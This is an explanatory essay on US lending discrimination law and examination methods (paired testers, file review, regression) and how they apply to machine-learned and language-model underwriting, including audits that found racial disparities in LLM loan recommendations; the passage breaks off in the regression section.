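# Testing lending models for disparate impact: the examination methods of the 1990s and whether they work on machine learning

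## What is lending discrimination in law, and what would a test have to show?

United States law has defined two forms of lending discrimination. A lender may treat a person seeking credit worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, or it may apply a neutral rule that burdens one group more than others without an adequate reason. Since the 1990s, federal bank regulators have looked for discrimination by reading loan files side by side, running regressions on race and comparing approval rates, and testers have posed as matched pairs of applicants at the same lender. Those methods took shape when loan officers made most decisions. Many decisions now come from an underwriting model, which is a statistical or machine-learned formula that turns an application into a risk score. Whether a test designed for loan officers can detect discrimination by a model depends on what the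 law forbids and on how officers and models each reach a decision.

### The statutes

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of homes on the basis of race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. The only loans it covers are mortgages, home equity loans and loans to build or repair a home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers every kind of credit, including credit cards, car loans and loans to small businesses, so mortgage lenders must obey both statutes. Congress passed ECOA to stop lenders from discriminating against women and later added race, color, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance.

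The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires lenders to report data on their mortgages, which regulators and plaintiffs can search for discriminatory patterns, as Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Fair Lending Model*, an interview study of how lenders test for discrimination. The Act does not itself forbid discrimination. Since a 1989 amendment, the data have also included each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether the lender approved the application. No comparable public record exists for credit cards, car loans or personal loans, where federal rules generally bar lenders from asking about race. Much of the evidence on lending discrimination therefore concerns mortgages.

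The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on workers' complaints. Bank regulators, Black and colleagues note, can inspect lenders routinely, even when no one suspects them of discrimination. In these inspections, called fair lending examinations, examiners need a way to find discrimination that no applicant has reported and that applicants may have had no way to notice.

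### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Five agencies wrote a shared manual for these examiners: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Federal Reserve Board, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA). The legal overview in their *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* is adapted from a joint policy statement of March 1994, and its examples still introduce the two doctrines well.

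Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. Occasionally the lender's own rule proves it, as when a credit card has a limit of $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for anyone older. More often an examiner has to infer it by comparing how the lender treated different applicants. In the agencies' example, a non-minority couple applies for a car loan, and the lender finds a court judgment against them in their credit report. The lender discusses it with them, learns that the court had vacated the judgment, and makes the loan. A minority couple then applies for a similar loan. Their credit report also contains adverse information, but the lender denies the loan without giving them a chance to discuss it.

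Nobody in this example voiced a racial preference, and the agencies did not require proof of prejudice or of a conscious intention to discriminate. If legitimate factors do not fully explain a difference in treatment, the lender has to account for it, and the agency can find discrimination if it does not believe the explanation. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), which compares discrimination law with consumer protection law, defines disparate treatment more narrowly, as basing a credit decision directly on a protected characteristic. The two definitions cover much the same conduct by a loan officer, but they differ for a formula, which uses race directly only if race is among its inputs.

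Disparate impact can occur even when a lender treats every applicant the same. The agencies' example is a lender that for ten years has refused to make home loans of less than $60,000. The minimum applies to everyone, but it disproportionately excludes minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of the houses where they live.

A disparity of this sort does not by itself break the law. A claim of disparate impact goes through three steps, which Gillis and colleagues trace to employment law:

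1. *A disparity.* The plaintiff shows that a particular practice produces worse outcomes for the protected group, meaning the group whose treatment is at issue, than for the comparison group, usually white applicants. With the loan minimum, this would mean comparing the shares of minority and white borrowers who need less than $60,000.
2. *A business justification.* The burden now passes to the lender, which has to show that the practice serves a real business need. The five agencies would not accept a hypothetical or speculative reason, but they did allow cost and profitability to count. The lender might show that processing a loan costs the same whatever its size, so that small loans lose money.
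3. *A less discriminatory alternative.* Even a justified practice fails if another one would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect. The plaintiff might propose a minimum of $40,000, or a flat fee that covers the processing cost.

The lender's intentions don't matter at any of the steps. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements kept Black workers out of better jobs. From 1977, Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA, referred to the doctrine as the "effects test."

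Regulation B has contained no effects test since July 21, 2026, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now reads ECOA as forbidding only intentional discrimination. Plaintiffs are contesting that reading in federal court, as Consumer Finance Monitor reports. According to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other housing credit, and under some state laws for other loans (*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*). The Supreme Court upheld impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

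### How an officer decides and how a model decides

In 1990 a mortgage application typically went to a loan officer, who put together a file with proof of income, a credit report and an appraisal of the house. Written guidelines set limits, commonly that an applicant's total debt payments should be no more than about 36 percent of gross income. But the lender's staff could accept a higher ratio from someone with large savings, believe an explanation for a late payment, or ask for one more document instead of denying the application.

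Applicants who were clearly qualified or clearly unqualified had little need for this flexibility. The five agencies saw a greater risk of disparate treatment in close cases. Lenders have the most discretion in these cases, and an applicant's success can depend on how much help the lender offers in completing the application. Lenders are not required to offer that help, but if they do, they must offer it evenhandedly.

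An underwriting model replaces most of this judgment with a formula. The lender starts with records of past loans that show what it knew about each borrower at the time of application and whether the borrower later defaulted. A fitting procedure searches for the formula that best predicts default from those facts. For each new applicant, the lender enters the same kinds of facts (the inputs) and compares the resulting score with a cutoff, the score at which it switches from denying to approving.

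The older kind of model is a scorecard, which assigns points for each input and adds them up. Here is an invented example with four inputs and a cutoff of 130 points.

| Input | Best band | Middle band | Worst band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | None: 60 | One: 35 | Two or more: 10 |
| Share of credit card limits in use | Under 30%: 50 | 30–70%: 30 | Over 70%: 10 |
| Age of oldest account | Over 7 years: 40 | 2–7 years: 25 | Under 2 years: 10 |
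| Debt payments as a share of income | Under 30%: 50 | 30–45%: 30 | Over 45%: 5 |

Suppose an applicant has one late payment, has used half of their card limits, opened their oldest account ten years ago and spends 35 percent of their income on debt payments. The score is 35 + 30 + 40 + 30 = 135, and the lender approves the loan. If the oldest account were five years old, the score would be 120 and the lender would deny it. Anyone with the table can see that the 15 points lost for the newer account changed the decision.

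Scorecards usually come from logistic regression, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where p is the probability that the borrower repays, each x describes one fact about the applicant, and each b is the weight that the fitting procedure gives to that fact. The lender rescales the weights into points.

Many machine-learned models use boosted decision trees instead. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. Is more than 70 percent of the card limit in use? If so, is the oldest account less than two years old? Each path through the questions ends in a number that moves the applicant's predicted risk up or down. The fitting procedure grows one tree, measures where its predictions miss, grows a second tree to correct the misses, and carries on in this way, often for hundreds of trees. The score is their sum:

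F(x) = F₀ + η·T₁(x) + η·T₂(x) + … + η·Tₘ(x)

Here F₀ is a starting value, T₁(x) is the number that the first tree assigns to applicant x, and η is a small fraction, often 0.1 or less, that limits each tree's influence.

Such a model can use hundreds of inputs, and none of them has a fixed number of points. Heavy card use might greatly lower the score of an applicant with a short credit history but barely change the score of an applicant with a long one. This flexibility often lets boosted trees predict default better than a scorecard does, but it also means that nobody can read the reason for a denial directly from the formula, the way they can with the table above.

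Scorecards and boosted trees share two properties that matter for testing. First, the lender gives the model no race field. The practitioners whom Black and colleagues interviewed described reviews of every input to catch protected characteristics and obvious proxies for them, though an input can carry information about race without being an obvious proxy. Second, the model treats identical files identically, whereas a loan officer who is tired or likes an applicant might phone one couple about a court judgment and not another. Staff may still treat applicants inconsistently when they help with paperwork or override a score, so the older concerns apply there.

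So the model is more like the $60,000 minimum than the lender in the car-loan example. Like the minimum, it is a neutral rule that the lender applies to everybody, though it is far more complicated.

### Four things a test might show

A test might show whether the lender treated similar applicants the same way, which is the question in disparate treatment. The natural method is to compare two applicants, or two files, that differ in race and little else. What counts as similar depends on whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision. With a loan officer, the applicants must be similar in everything the officer could properly have weighed, including things that never reached the file. With a model, they only need to have the same inputs. They then receive the same score by construction, so an examiner who checks this confirms only that the software works.

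A test might show that outcomes differ by group. Suppose the invented scorecard is applied to 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, and 700 of the white applicants and 500 of the Black applicants reach 130 points. The gap exists even though the lender scored every file by the same table. Measuring it requires knowing or estimating each applicant's group, but not explaining why the scores differ. This measurement corresponds to the first step of an impact claim.

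A test might show that the difference reflects credit risk. If Black and white borrowers with the same score default at the same rate, the score indicates the same risk for both groups, and the lender has the beginnings of a business justification. If Black borrowers default less often than white borrowers with the same score, the scorecard understates their creditworthiness. A lender may also defend the difference on grounds of cost and profit. The evidence is limited because nobody can observe repayment on loans the lender never made.

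Finally, a test might show that no better alternative exists, which is the question at the third step. Even when a model predicts default accurately, another model can predict it about as well with a smaller gap between groups. This is the hardest of the four to establish, because finding one such model disproves the claim, while a search that finds none rules out only the models tested.

A lender can do well on one of these and badly on another. The scorecard in the example treats similar applicants the same but produces a gap of 20 percentage points. We can't tell from this whether the gap reflects differences in risk, or whether a different table would have narrowed it.

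The tests of the 1990s mostly addressed disparate treatment. Paired applicants, side-by-side file reviews and regressions on race all test whether an applicant's race changed how the lender treated that applicant. Comparisons of approval rates did address disparate impact, but examiners used them largely to decide where to look more closely. The five agencies' manual has about 23 pages of instructions for carrying out an examination. Credit scoring and disparate impact share roughly one of those pages, with further guidance in an appendix. The agencies stated explicitly that their procedures "do not call for examiners to plan examinations" around disparate impact. They offered the guidance so that examiners would recognize a disparate impact problem if they came across one.

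## How do paired-applicant tests work, and can they be run on a model?

The most direct way to find out whether race changes how a lender treats people is to send it two customers who differ in race and little else. Researchers and civil rights groups tested landlords and real estate agents this way for decades before they tried it on mortgage lenders.

### The protocol

Turner, Freiberg and colleagues (2002), in *All Other Things Being Equal*, give an unusually full account of the method. For the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the Urban Institute, a research organization, ran about 250 paired-applicant tests of mortgage lenders in Los Angeles and Chicago. The tests went as follows:

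1. *Choosing lenders.* Staff started from the lenders that report under HMDA and kept those with at least 90 applications a year and a local office open to first-time buyers. That left 67 of 515 lenders in Los Angeles and 106 of 793 in Chicago. They then drew lenders at random, giving the larger ones a higher chance.
2. *Matching testers.* Each pair had one white tester and one Black or Hispanic tester, matched on sex and age. Both received an invented income, debts, savings, job and rent, along with one or two late payments. The profiles were almost identical, but the minority tester's was always slightly better, so that finances could not explain worse treatment.
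3. *The visit.* The testers made separate appointments, usually one to five days apart. Each asked the loan officer what price of house they could afford and how large a loan they might get. They answered questions about their finances but did not bargain or express a preference for any kind of loan.
4. *Separate reports.* Each tester filled in a standard form and wrote a chronological account of the visit. Coordinators checked both, and monitored a voicemail number for follow-up calls.
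5. *The count.* For each kind of treatment, analysts recorded whether the lender had treated the pair alike, favored the white tester or favored the minority tester.

In one Los Angeles test, two women saw the same loan officer two days apart. The officer estimated that the white tester could borrow $332,500 and the Black tester $237,500. The gap is hard to explain innocently, but officers are also inconsistent for reasons unrelated to race, and one pair of testers isn't enough to distinguish discrimination from that inconsistency.

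### Gross and net measures

Suppose researchers send 100 pairs to lenders. The lenders treat 52 pairs alike, favor the white tester in 30 and favor the Black tester in 18. The gross measure of white-favored treatment is 30 percent. The net measure subtracts the cases that went the other way:

net = (30 − 18) / 100 = 12 percentage points

If lenders favored the Black tester only by accident, accidents presumably favored the white tester about as often, and the net figure estimates how often lenders discriminated. But if some lenders really favor Black customers, the net figure understates discrimination against Black customers, as Turner and colleagues point out. The gross figure overstates discrimination because it counts every accident that favored the white tester.

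Analysts judge whether the imbalance could be chance by looking only at the 48 pairs with unequal treatment. If each of these were a coin flip, a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 18 would occur about 11 percent of the time. With 400 pairs in the same proportions, it would occur less than 0.1 percent of the time. Paired tests therefore need large samples, and each in-person test is expensive.

### What the tests found

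In the HUD study, lenders treated most pairs alike on basic matters, such as whether they would name a loan amount. When treatment differed, it often favored the white tester. The table gives some of the larger gaps Turner and colleagues found, followed by two differences that were not statistically significant.

| Treatment | Pairs | White tester favored | Minority tester favored | Net (points) |
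|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher loan amount quoted | Hispanic/white, Chicago | 51.9% | 19.2% | 32.7 |
| More loan products described | Black/white, Chicago | 48.2% | 21.4% | 26.8 |
| More advice on qualifying | Black/white, Los Angeles | 43.2% | 18.9% | 24.3 |
| Follow-up contact | Black/white, Chicago | 12.7% | 1.3% | 11.4 |
| Any loan amount provided | Hispanic/white, Los Angeles | 11.4% | 1.3% | 10.1 |
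| Higher loan amount quoted | Black/white, Chicago | 26.9% | 17.3% | 9.6 |
| Higher loan amount quoted | Black/white, Los Angeles | 32.6% | 26.1% | 6.5 |

Lenders in Chicago quoted Hispanic testers an average loan amount of about $180,300, and their white partners about $190,200. Results varied across cities and groups. In Los Angeles, Hispanic testers received more follow-up contacts than their partners. Because the tests compared so many kinds of treatment, a few gaps would look significant by chance. *Other Things Being Equal*, a later analysis by Turner, Godfrey and Ross, found that the overall pattern in Los Angeles was not statistically different from equal treatment. In Chicago, large lenders treated minority testers better than small lenders did.

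The regulators had tried testers earlier. In 1993 the OCC announced that it would use them for the first time in its 130-year history (Los Angeles Times, 1993). According to its *Fair Lending Pilot Testing Program Summary Report* (1996), the agency then sent testers to seven national banks and one mortgage subsidiary, mostly chosen because they received unusually few minority applications, and found no violations.

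Eight institutions are too few to say much about banks in general, and some of the visits were unlikely to reveal discrimination. In one test, loan officers asked only one of 26 testers about savings, investments or credit history. In another, officers differed widely in how much time and information they gave, but each officer treated all their testers alike. If the two testers in a pair had seen different officers, the difference in treatment would have looked like discrimination. The OCC concluded that it should send at least four pairs to a single office and use testers when complaints or examiners' findings pointed to a problem that arose before people applied.

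Bank regulators have continued to use testers occasionally. In 1998 the OCC said that it considered matched-pair tests case by case. According to *Comparative File Review vs Matched-Pair Testing* (2026), a guide by the consultancy RATA Associates, the phrase "matched pair" does not appear in the five agencies' examination procedures. The procedures rely instead on real loan files. Tester evidence has still supported lawsuits, including the CFPB and Justice Department's 2016 suit against BancorpSouth.

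Email makes much larger samples affordable. Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016), in *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, wrote to 5,181 mortgage loan originators, the salespeople who help customers apply. Each originator received two inquiries a week apart, signed with names that birth and census records associate with white or Black men. Some inquiries also mentioned a credit score. Among originators who heard from one customer of each race, 17.88 percent replied only to the white name and 16.07 percent replied only to the Black name. The net difference was 1.81 points, so reporting only the 17.88 percent would overstate it about tenfold. The net difference falls just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level.

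The CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024) describes how the agency and the Justice Department returned to in-person visits to test small-business lending. Fifty pairs of testers visited branches of 23 large banks in Fairfax County, Virginia, and Nassau County, New York, and secretly recorded the conversations. Bankers expressed interest in an application from 40 percent of the white testers and 23 percent of the Black testers, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Study on Differential Treatment of Black and White Small Business* (2024). Bankers also suggested products the tester had not asked for, such as business credit cards, in 58 percent of visits by Black testers and 40 percent of visits by white testers. These products were often a worse fit for the testers' invented businesses.

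The CFPB found no significant difference in how much financial information bankers requested, although an earlier study with 26 pairs had found that bankers asked Black testers for more. All the CFPB's testers posed as well-qualified borrowers. Earlier research found more discrimination against marginal applicants, so the results may understate the discrimination they face.

### Why testers stop before applying

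None of these studies tested a decision to approve or deny a loan. A formal application requires a Social Security number and a credit check, and an invented person has no credit record. Knowingly giving a bank false information to get a loan is also a federal crime. The HUD testers were told never to authorize a credit check. When both members of one pair declined, the loan officer still gave the white tester an estimate of $200,000, but told the Hispanic tester four days later that meeting without a check would be a waste of time.

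Paired-applicant tests cover the inquiry stage, where a lender's records are thinnest. A customer who gives up after a discouraging meeting never appears in HMDA data or in a loan file. But treatment at this stage may not predict what happens later. Hanson, Hawley and Martin matched the email results to real loans in *Does Differential Treatment Translate to Differential Outcomes for Minority Borrowers?* and found that a lender's net difference in treatment was unrelated to whether its Black borrowers got high-cost loans.

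### Heckman's objection

The economist James Heckman objected that researchers can match testers only on the characteristics they think of. If the white testers are more comfortable talking about money, loan officers may be responding to that rather than to race.

Paired tests can still mislead even if the two groups of testers are equally impressive on average. Suppose officers give extra help to anyone whose impression on them exceeds a fixed threshold. Impressions average zero in both groups, but they vary more among the white testers, with a standard deviation of 1 against 0.5 for the Black testers. If impressions are normally distributed and the threshold is 1, officers help about 16 percent of the white testers and 2 percent of the Black testers. If the threshold is −1, they help about 84 percent and 98 percent. The officers apply the same rule to everyone in both cases. A difference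 in spread can create a gap or hide one, depending on how demanding the officers are relative to the profiles the researchers chose.

One way to address this problem is to record the testers' real characteristics, as HUD's later housing studies did. In a 2008 paper, Ross and coauthors checked whether differences between testers affected the results of an in-person lending study. According to Hanson and colleagues, Ross's team could not reject the hypothesis that the testers were alike. This is somewhat reassuring, but a modest sample could easily miss a difference that mattered.

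Testers who know the purpose of the study may notice what they expect to, and recordings and factual questions help with this problem. In the CFPB's tests, white testers rated the customer service more highly, but a count of specific courtesies, such as a greeting or an offer of a seat, showed no significant difference. Some testers may have sensed a coldness that the count missed, or the ratings may reflect the testers' expectations.

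Email tests use no actors, which answers the simplest form of the objection. But originators can still guess at what the message leaves out, and both the average and the spread of their guesses may differ by race. Names can also suggest social class. Hanson and colleagues did at least randomize which name appeared on the first email. In the HUD study, the white tester always went first to avoid arousing suspicion, so if officers tended to treat a second, similar customer differently, the difference would have looked like an effect of race.

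### Changing one field in a model

With a model, an analyst can copy a real application, change one field, and compare the two scores. The test needs no matched actors, and changes in a loan officer's mood can't affect the result. The analyst can repeat the comparison for every applicant on file and check whether the change affects approval or the interest rate. Heckman's objection about testers largely disappears, because the two files are identical except for the changed field.

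It is hard to decide which field to change when testing an underwriting model, because the model normally has no race field. The invented scorecard in the previous section would therefore pass a race-swap test even if it approved 70 percent of white applicants and 5 percent of Black applicants, so an examiner learns nothing about disparate impact from a pass. Race-blind systems also have unequal approval rates in practice. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper on human and automated credit decisions, reports that minority applicants are less likely than white applicants to be approved by race-blind government underwriting systems, and that minority applicants tend to have lower credit scores and higher leverage.

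The analyst could instead change something associated with race, such as a name, a college or a ZIP code. Suppose a model has 200 inputs, and changing an applicant's ZIP code from a mostly Black one to a mostly white one raises their score by eight points. This measures the effect of one input on one applicant's score. Even if the score had not changed, the other 199 inputs could still have carried much the same information as the ZIP code.

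The altered applicant may also be implausible. Moving a $140,000 house to a ZIP code where nothing sells for less than $600,000 creates a loan unlike any in the model's training data. A boosted-tree model will still score it, but the result depends on where the model's yes-or-no rules happened to divide other borrowers' data. The analyst can make the applicant realistic by raising the house price and income too, but those are legitimate credit factors, so the comparison no longer isolates anything to do with race.

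Even when a realistic swap changes the decision, the ZIP code may predict default for reasons unrelated to race. Finding out whether it serves as a proxy for race takes a different kind of test.

### Language models

Swapping an applicant's name becomes informative again with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a model is trained on enormous amounts of text rather than a lender's repayment records, and its input can include an applicant's name, address or letter of explanation. Race can therefore affect its answer even without a race field, which is much the same reason that swapping names was informative with loan officers.

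Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, ran the first such test on mortgage underwriting. They took 1,000 real applications from the 2022 HMDA data and made six versions of each, labeling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate, then fitted this equation:

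y = β₁ · CreditScore + β₂ · Black + φ + u

Here y is the recommendation, φ is a separate constant for each original application, and u is random error. Because of φ, the equation compares versions of the same application, so β₂ measures the effect of the label "Black" with everything else unchanged.

The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants, about the same effect as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap was 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores. Bowen and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven more models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the approval results varied. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone, so their approval rates could hardly differ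 by race.

A lender would be unlikely to state an applicant's race in this way, so the more realistic experiments left the label out. Replacing white names with distinctively Black ones lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised rates by 0.10 points. Moving the applicant from the city with a state's lowest share of Black residents to the city with its highest share raised rates by 0.06 points but had no significant effect on approvals. These gaps are not purely effects of race, since names and cities also convey other things about people.

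These models were current in April 2024 and are several generations old, so the results are historical. The most recent test, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), also used small, older models, with seven or eight billion parameters each. *Hidden in the Reasons* used 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each model received the original application and a copy that replaced the neighborhood's minority share of the population and relative income with those of a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area. The two neighborhoods' relative incomes were within ten percentage points of each other. The test covered three minority groups in each of five states, for 15 combinations in all.

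| Model | Combinations with significantly more denials for the minority neighborhood | Example of denial rates (minority vs. white neighborhood) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 15 | 54.7% vs. 34.0% (Hispanic, New York) |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 of 15 | 50.4% vs. 37.3% (Hispanic, New York) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 15 | 68.7% vs. 62.5% (Black, New York) |
| Mistral-7B | 2 of 15 | 49.8% vs. 47.5% (Black, Illinois) |

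The gaps are much larger than those for names or cities in the earlier study, but the signal was also much stronger. The prompt gave the neighborhood's minority percentage as a labeled number, which a lender could leave out. The experiment shows that some models treat that number as a reason to deny a loan, but not how often they would infer race from an ordinary application.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the reasons the models gave when they denied both versions. Mistral-7B, which had almost no gap in its decisions, listed significantly more reasons for the minority-neighborhood version in 12 of the 15 combinations. A test that counted only approvals would have missed this difference, which matters because an applicant with more listed faults has more to fix before reapplying.

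Instructing the model to avoid bias helped in one study but not consistently in the other. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias," the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap shrank by about 60 percent. Agarwal and colleagues tried three anti-bias instructions, including one that told the models to ignore neighborhood demographics, and found no consistent improvement; some gaps grew. Because the studies used different models, prompts and racial signals, a lender would have to test the exact system it uses and retest it whenever the model or instructions change.

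Bowen and colleagues thought their results mattered more for uses such as customer service chatbots, which routinely receive names and locations, than for underwriting, which they did not expect lenders to hand to an off-the-shelf language model. A chatbot that answers first inquiries does part of the job of the loan officers whom the HUD testers visited. Outsiders can test it the way Hanson and colleagues tested loan originators, by sending the same question many times under different names, without a credit check or the lender's permission to look inside the model.

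## How do bank examiners use loan files and regression to look for discrimination?

Bank examiners use the application, credit report, appraisal and notes in a lender's files to review decisions the lender has already made. Testers can't examine these decisions because they have to stop before applying for a loan. In a comparative file review, an examiner reads denied applications from the protected group alongside approved applications from the comparison group. In a regression test, an economist fits an equation to hundreds of the lender's decisions and checks whether race still predicts the outcome after accounting for credit factors.

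The OCC issued a fair lending booklet in October 1997 and replaced it in December 2000 with *Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2000), which incorporated procedures shared with the other bank regulators. The agencies revised the shared procedures in August 2009, and examiners still use that version. The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023) contains it, and the CFPB (2026) is "temporarily adopting" it for its examinations. The OCC removed disparate impact from its booklet in July 2025, and the CFPB removed it from its review procedures a year later, according to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026). File review and regression remain in the procedures because examiners use both to look for disparate treatment.

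### Reading files side by side

Examiners first limit the comparison to one loan product, market, lending office, period and pair of groups. The OCC tells them, for example, to compare Black applicants with white applicants and not to lump all minority groups together. They usually need at least five denials from the protected group and 20 approvals from the comparison group in the past 12 months. They can go ahead with fewer if the pattern is striking, as when a bank approves almost all of 100 white applicants and none of four Black applicants.

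The number of files depends on how many decisions the bank made. These ranges come from the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* (2009).

| Files | Number in the past year | Minimum to read | Maximum to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group denials | 5–50 | All | 50 |
| | 51–150 | 51 | 100 |
| | Over 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Comparison group approvals | 20–50 | 20 | Five times the denials read, up to 50 |
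| | 51–250 | 51 | Five times the denials read, up to 125 |
| | Over 250 | 100 | Five times the denials read, up to 300 |

Suppose a bank denied 60 Black applicants and approved 900 white applicants for the same kind of mortgage. If examiners read all 60 denials, they would also read between 100 and 300 approvals. They can read close to 100 if the bank has a strong compliance program.

Examiners set aside the clear cases and keep the marginal ones, where the bank had the most discretion. When there are many files, the OCC suggests starting with the approvals that took longest or had the largest loans relative to income, and with the denials that had the smallest loans relative to income. It also suggests looking for odd denials, such as one made a day after the application because the bank was "unable to verify" something.

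A denial can be marginal even when the applicant's debt is well above the bank's guideline. For example, an applicant's debt payments might take up 50 percent of income when the guideline is 36 percent, but the applicant may have enough savings to pay down the debt and meet the guideline. An approval is marginal if the applicant barely qualified, or qualified only because the bank waived a requirement or helped with the application.

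The examiner enters the marginal files in a spreadsheet, with a column for any help the bank gave each applicant. For each reason for denial, the examiner ranks the denied applicants from the protected group by the relevant qualification and uses the best-qualified one as the benchmark. Any approved applicant from the comparison group who was no better qualified than the benchmark is an "overlap," which the bank has to explain.

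Suppose a bank denied four Black applicants for having too much debt, with debt payments of 41, 43, 47 and 52 percent of income. The marginal white applicants it approved had ratios of 35, 38, 42 and 45 percent. The benchmark is the denied Black applicant with the lowest ratio, 41 percent. The approvals at 42 and 45 percent overlap with it because those applicants had higher ratios. The approval at 45 percent also overlaps with the denial at 43 percent, so the examiner has three pairs to ask about. If the bank had approved nobody above 40 percent, there would be no overlaps.

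The ratios in the files may reflect unequal treatment, so examiners recalculate them the same way for every applicant. In an example from the five agencies, a bank counts short-term overtime pay for an applicant from the comparison group, which lowers that applicant's debt ratio to 42 percent. It ignores the overtime pay of an applicant from the protected group and denies the loan at 46 percent. Counting the overtime would have lowered the denied applicant's ratio to 41 percent, so the examiner uses that figure.

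An overlap is not yet a finding of discrimination. Banks offer many explanations, and the agencies describe how examiners should check each one.

| The bank's explanation | What examiners ask for |
|---|---|
| The approved applicant was already a customer | Cases where the bank gave the same weight to a protected group applicant's relationship with it |
| One underwriter was stricter than another | Evidence that each treated both groups alike and served similar proportions of the protected group |
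| The underwriter had a "gut feeling" | A specific fact or event behind the feeling |
| Staff did not know the applicant's race | Proof that they could not have known; if they met the applicant, examiners assume they knew |
| The bank was inconsistent with everyone | Similar protected group applicants who received the favorable treatment about as often |

Favoritism can be an acceptable explanation for a difference in treatment. For example, a bank may lawfully approve an unqualified white applicant who is a celebrity or a relative of an important customer, and deny a similar Black applicant who is neither.

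The OCC treats even one clear pair as an apparent violation, meaning only that the bank must still explain it. If examiners find some evidence but no clear pattern, they read more files. An agency must refer the matter to the Justice Department if it has reason to believe that a lender has a pattern or practice of discriminatory denials.

In this comparison, examiners look for denied Black applicants who were as qualified as approved white applicants, but not for denied white applicants who were as qualified as approved Black applicants. A bank that is inconsistent but does not discriminate can therefore produce overlaps, just as inconsistent loan officers raise the gross measure in a paired-applicant test. The last explanation in the table lets the bank respond by pointing to those denied white applicants. With enough files, a regression can use all the decisions at once.

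### Decatur Federal

In 1992, the Justice Department brought the first major enforcement case to rely on regression, against Decatur Federal Savings and Loan, a lender near Atlanta. The investigation followed a 1988 newspaper series, "The Color of Money," which showed how seldom Atlanta's banks and savings institutions lent in Black neighborhoods. The department's statisticians fitted logistic regressions to the lender's applications and found that race still helped predict denials after they accounted for credit factors. Decatur Federal settled and agreed to pay $1 million to 48 Black applicants it had turned down.

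Regulators learned from the case that a lender's own files could supply the data for a regression. The Federal Reserve and the OCC made the method part of their regular examinations during the 1990s.

### The Federal Reserve's two steps

Copying data from hundreds of loan files is expensive, so the Federal Reserve began with a cheaper test, as described by Calem and Longhofer (2000), in *Anatomy of a Fair-Lending Exam*, a case study of one examination. This test, known inside the Federal Reserve as step one, used only HMDA data. A program sorted applications by loan type, market, quarter of the decision, and whether one person or several had applied. It then matched each minority application with all the white applications in the same category that had a similar income and loan amount, and calculated the average gap:

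D = (1/n) · Σ(dᵢ − wᵢ)

n is the number of matched minority applications, dᵢ is 1 if the lender denied application i and 0 if it approved it, and wᵢ is the share of that application's white matches that the lender denied. If the lender denied 10 percent of a Black applicant's white matches, the applicant's own application adds 0.9 to the sum if it was denied and −0.1 if it was approved.

The large mortgage lender in the case study denied 17.3 percent of minority applicants for ordinary home purchase loans in one metropolitan area, and 8.4 percent of the white applicants matched to them. Examiners used the gap to choose a product and market for closer study. The Federal Reserve never drew a conclusion from step one alone, because the matching ignored credit history and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house.

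In step two, they paired each minority applicant with up to three similar white applicants and pulled the files. They read the bank's policies and interviewed its loan officers to learn which facts it considered, then collected 72 items of data. The final sample had 340 files, including 43 denials. Economists fitted a logistic regression of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + c·M

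The equation has the same form as the one behind a scorecard, which predicts whether the borrower will repay, but here p is the probability that the lender approves the application. Each x is a credit factor or another fact about the application, such as whether a broker submitted it. M is 1 for a minority applicant and 0 for a white applicant.

The race coefficient, c, is the difference in the log odds of approval between minority and white applicants who have the same value for every x. If c is zero, race adds nothing to the prediction, and if it is negative, the lender was less likely to approve minority applicants than white applicants with the same x values.

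Calem and Longhofer report a race coefficient of −1.079. Since e^−1.079 is about 0.34, a minority applicant's odds of approval were about a third of a comparable white applicant's. If race were unrelated to the decisions, a coefficient at least that far from zero would occur about 2 percent of the time.

Probabilities are easier to interpret than odds. Take a white applicant with an average income, a loan of no more than 80 percent of the house's value, and no serious problems on the credit report. The equation gives this applicant log odds of 3.614:

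1 / (1 + e^−3.614) = 97.4%

For a minority applicant with the same file, the log odds are 3.614 − 1.079 = 2.535:

1 / (1 + e^−2.535) = 92.7%

According to the equation, the lender denied 7.3 percent of such minority applicants and 2.6 percent of such white applicants, a difference of 4.7 percentage points and nearly a threefold difference in the denial rate. The gap widens as the file gets weaker. The last row below applies the published coefficients to an applicant with two weaknesses.

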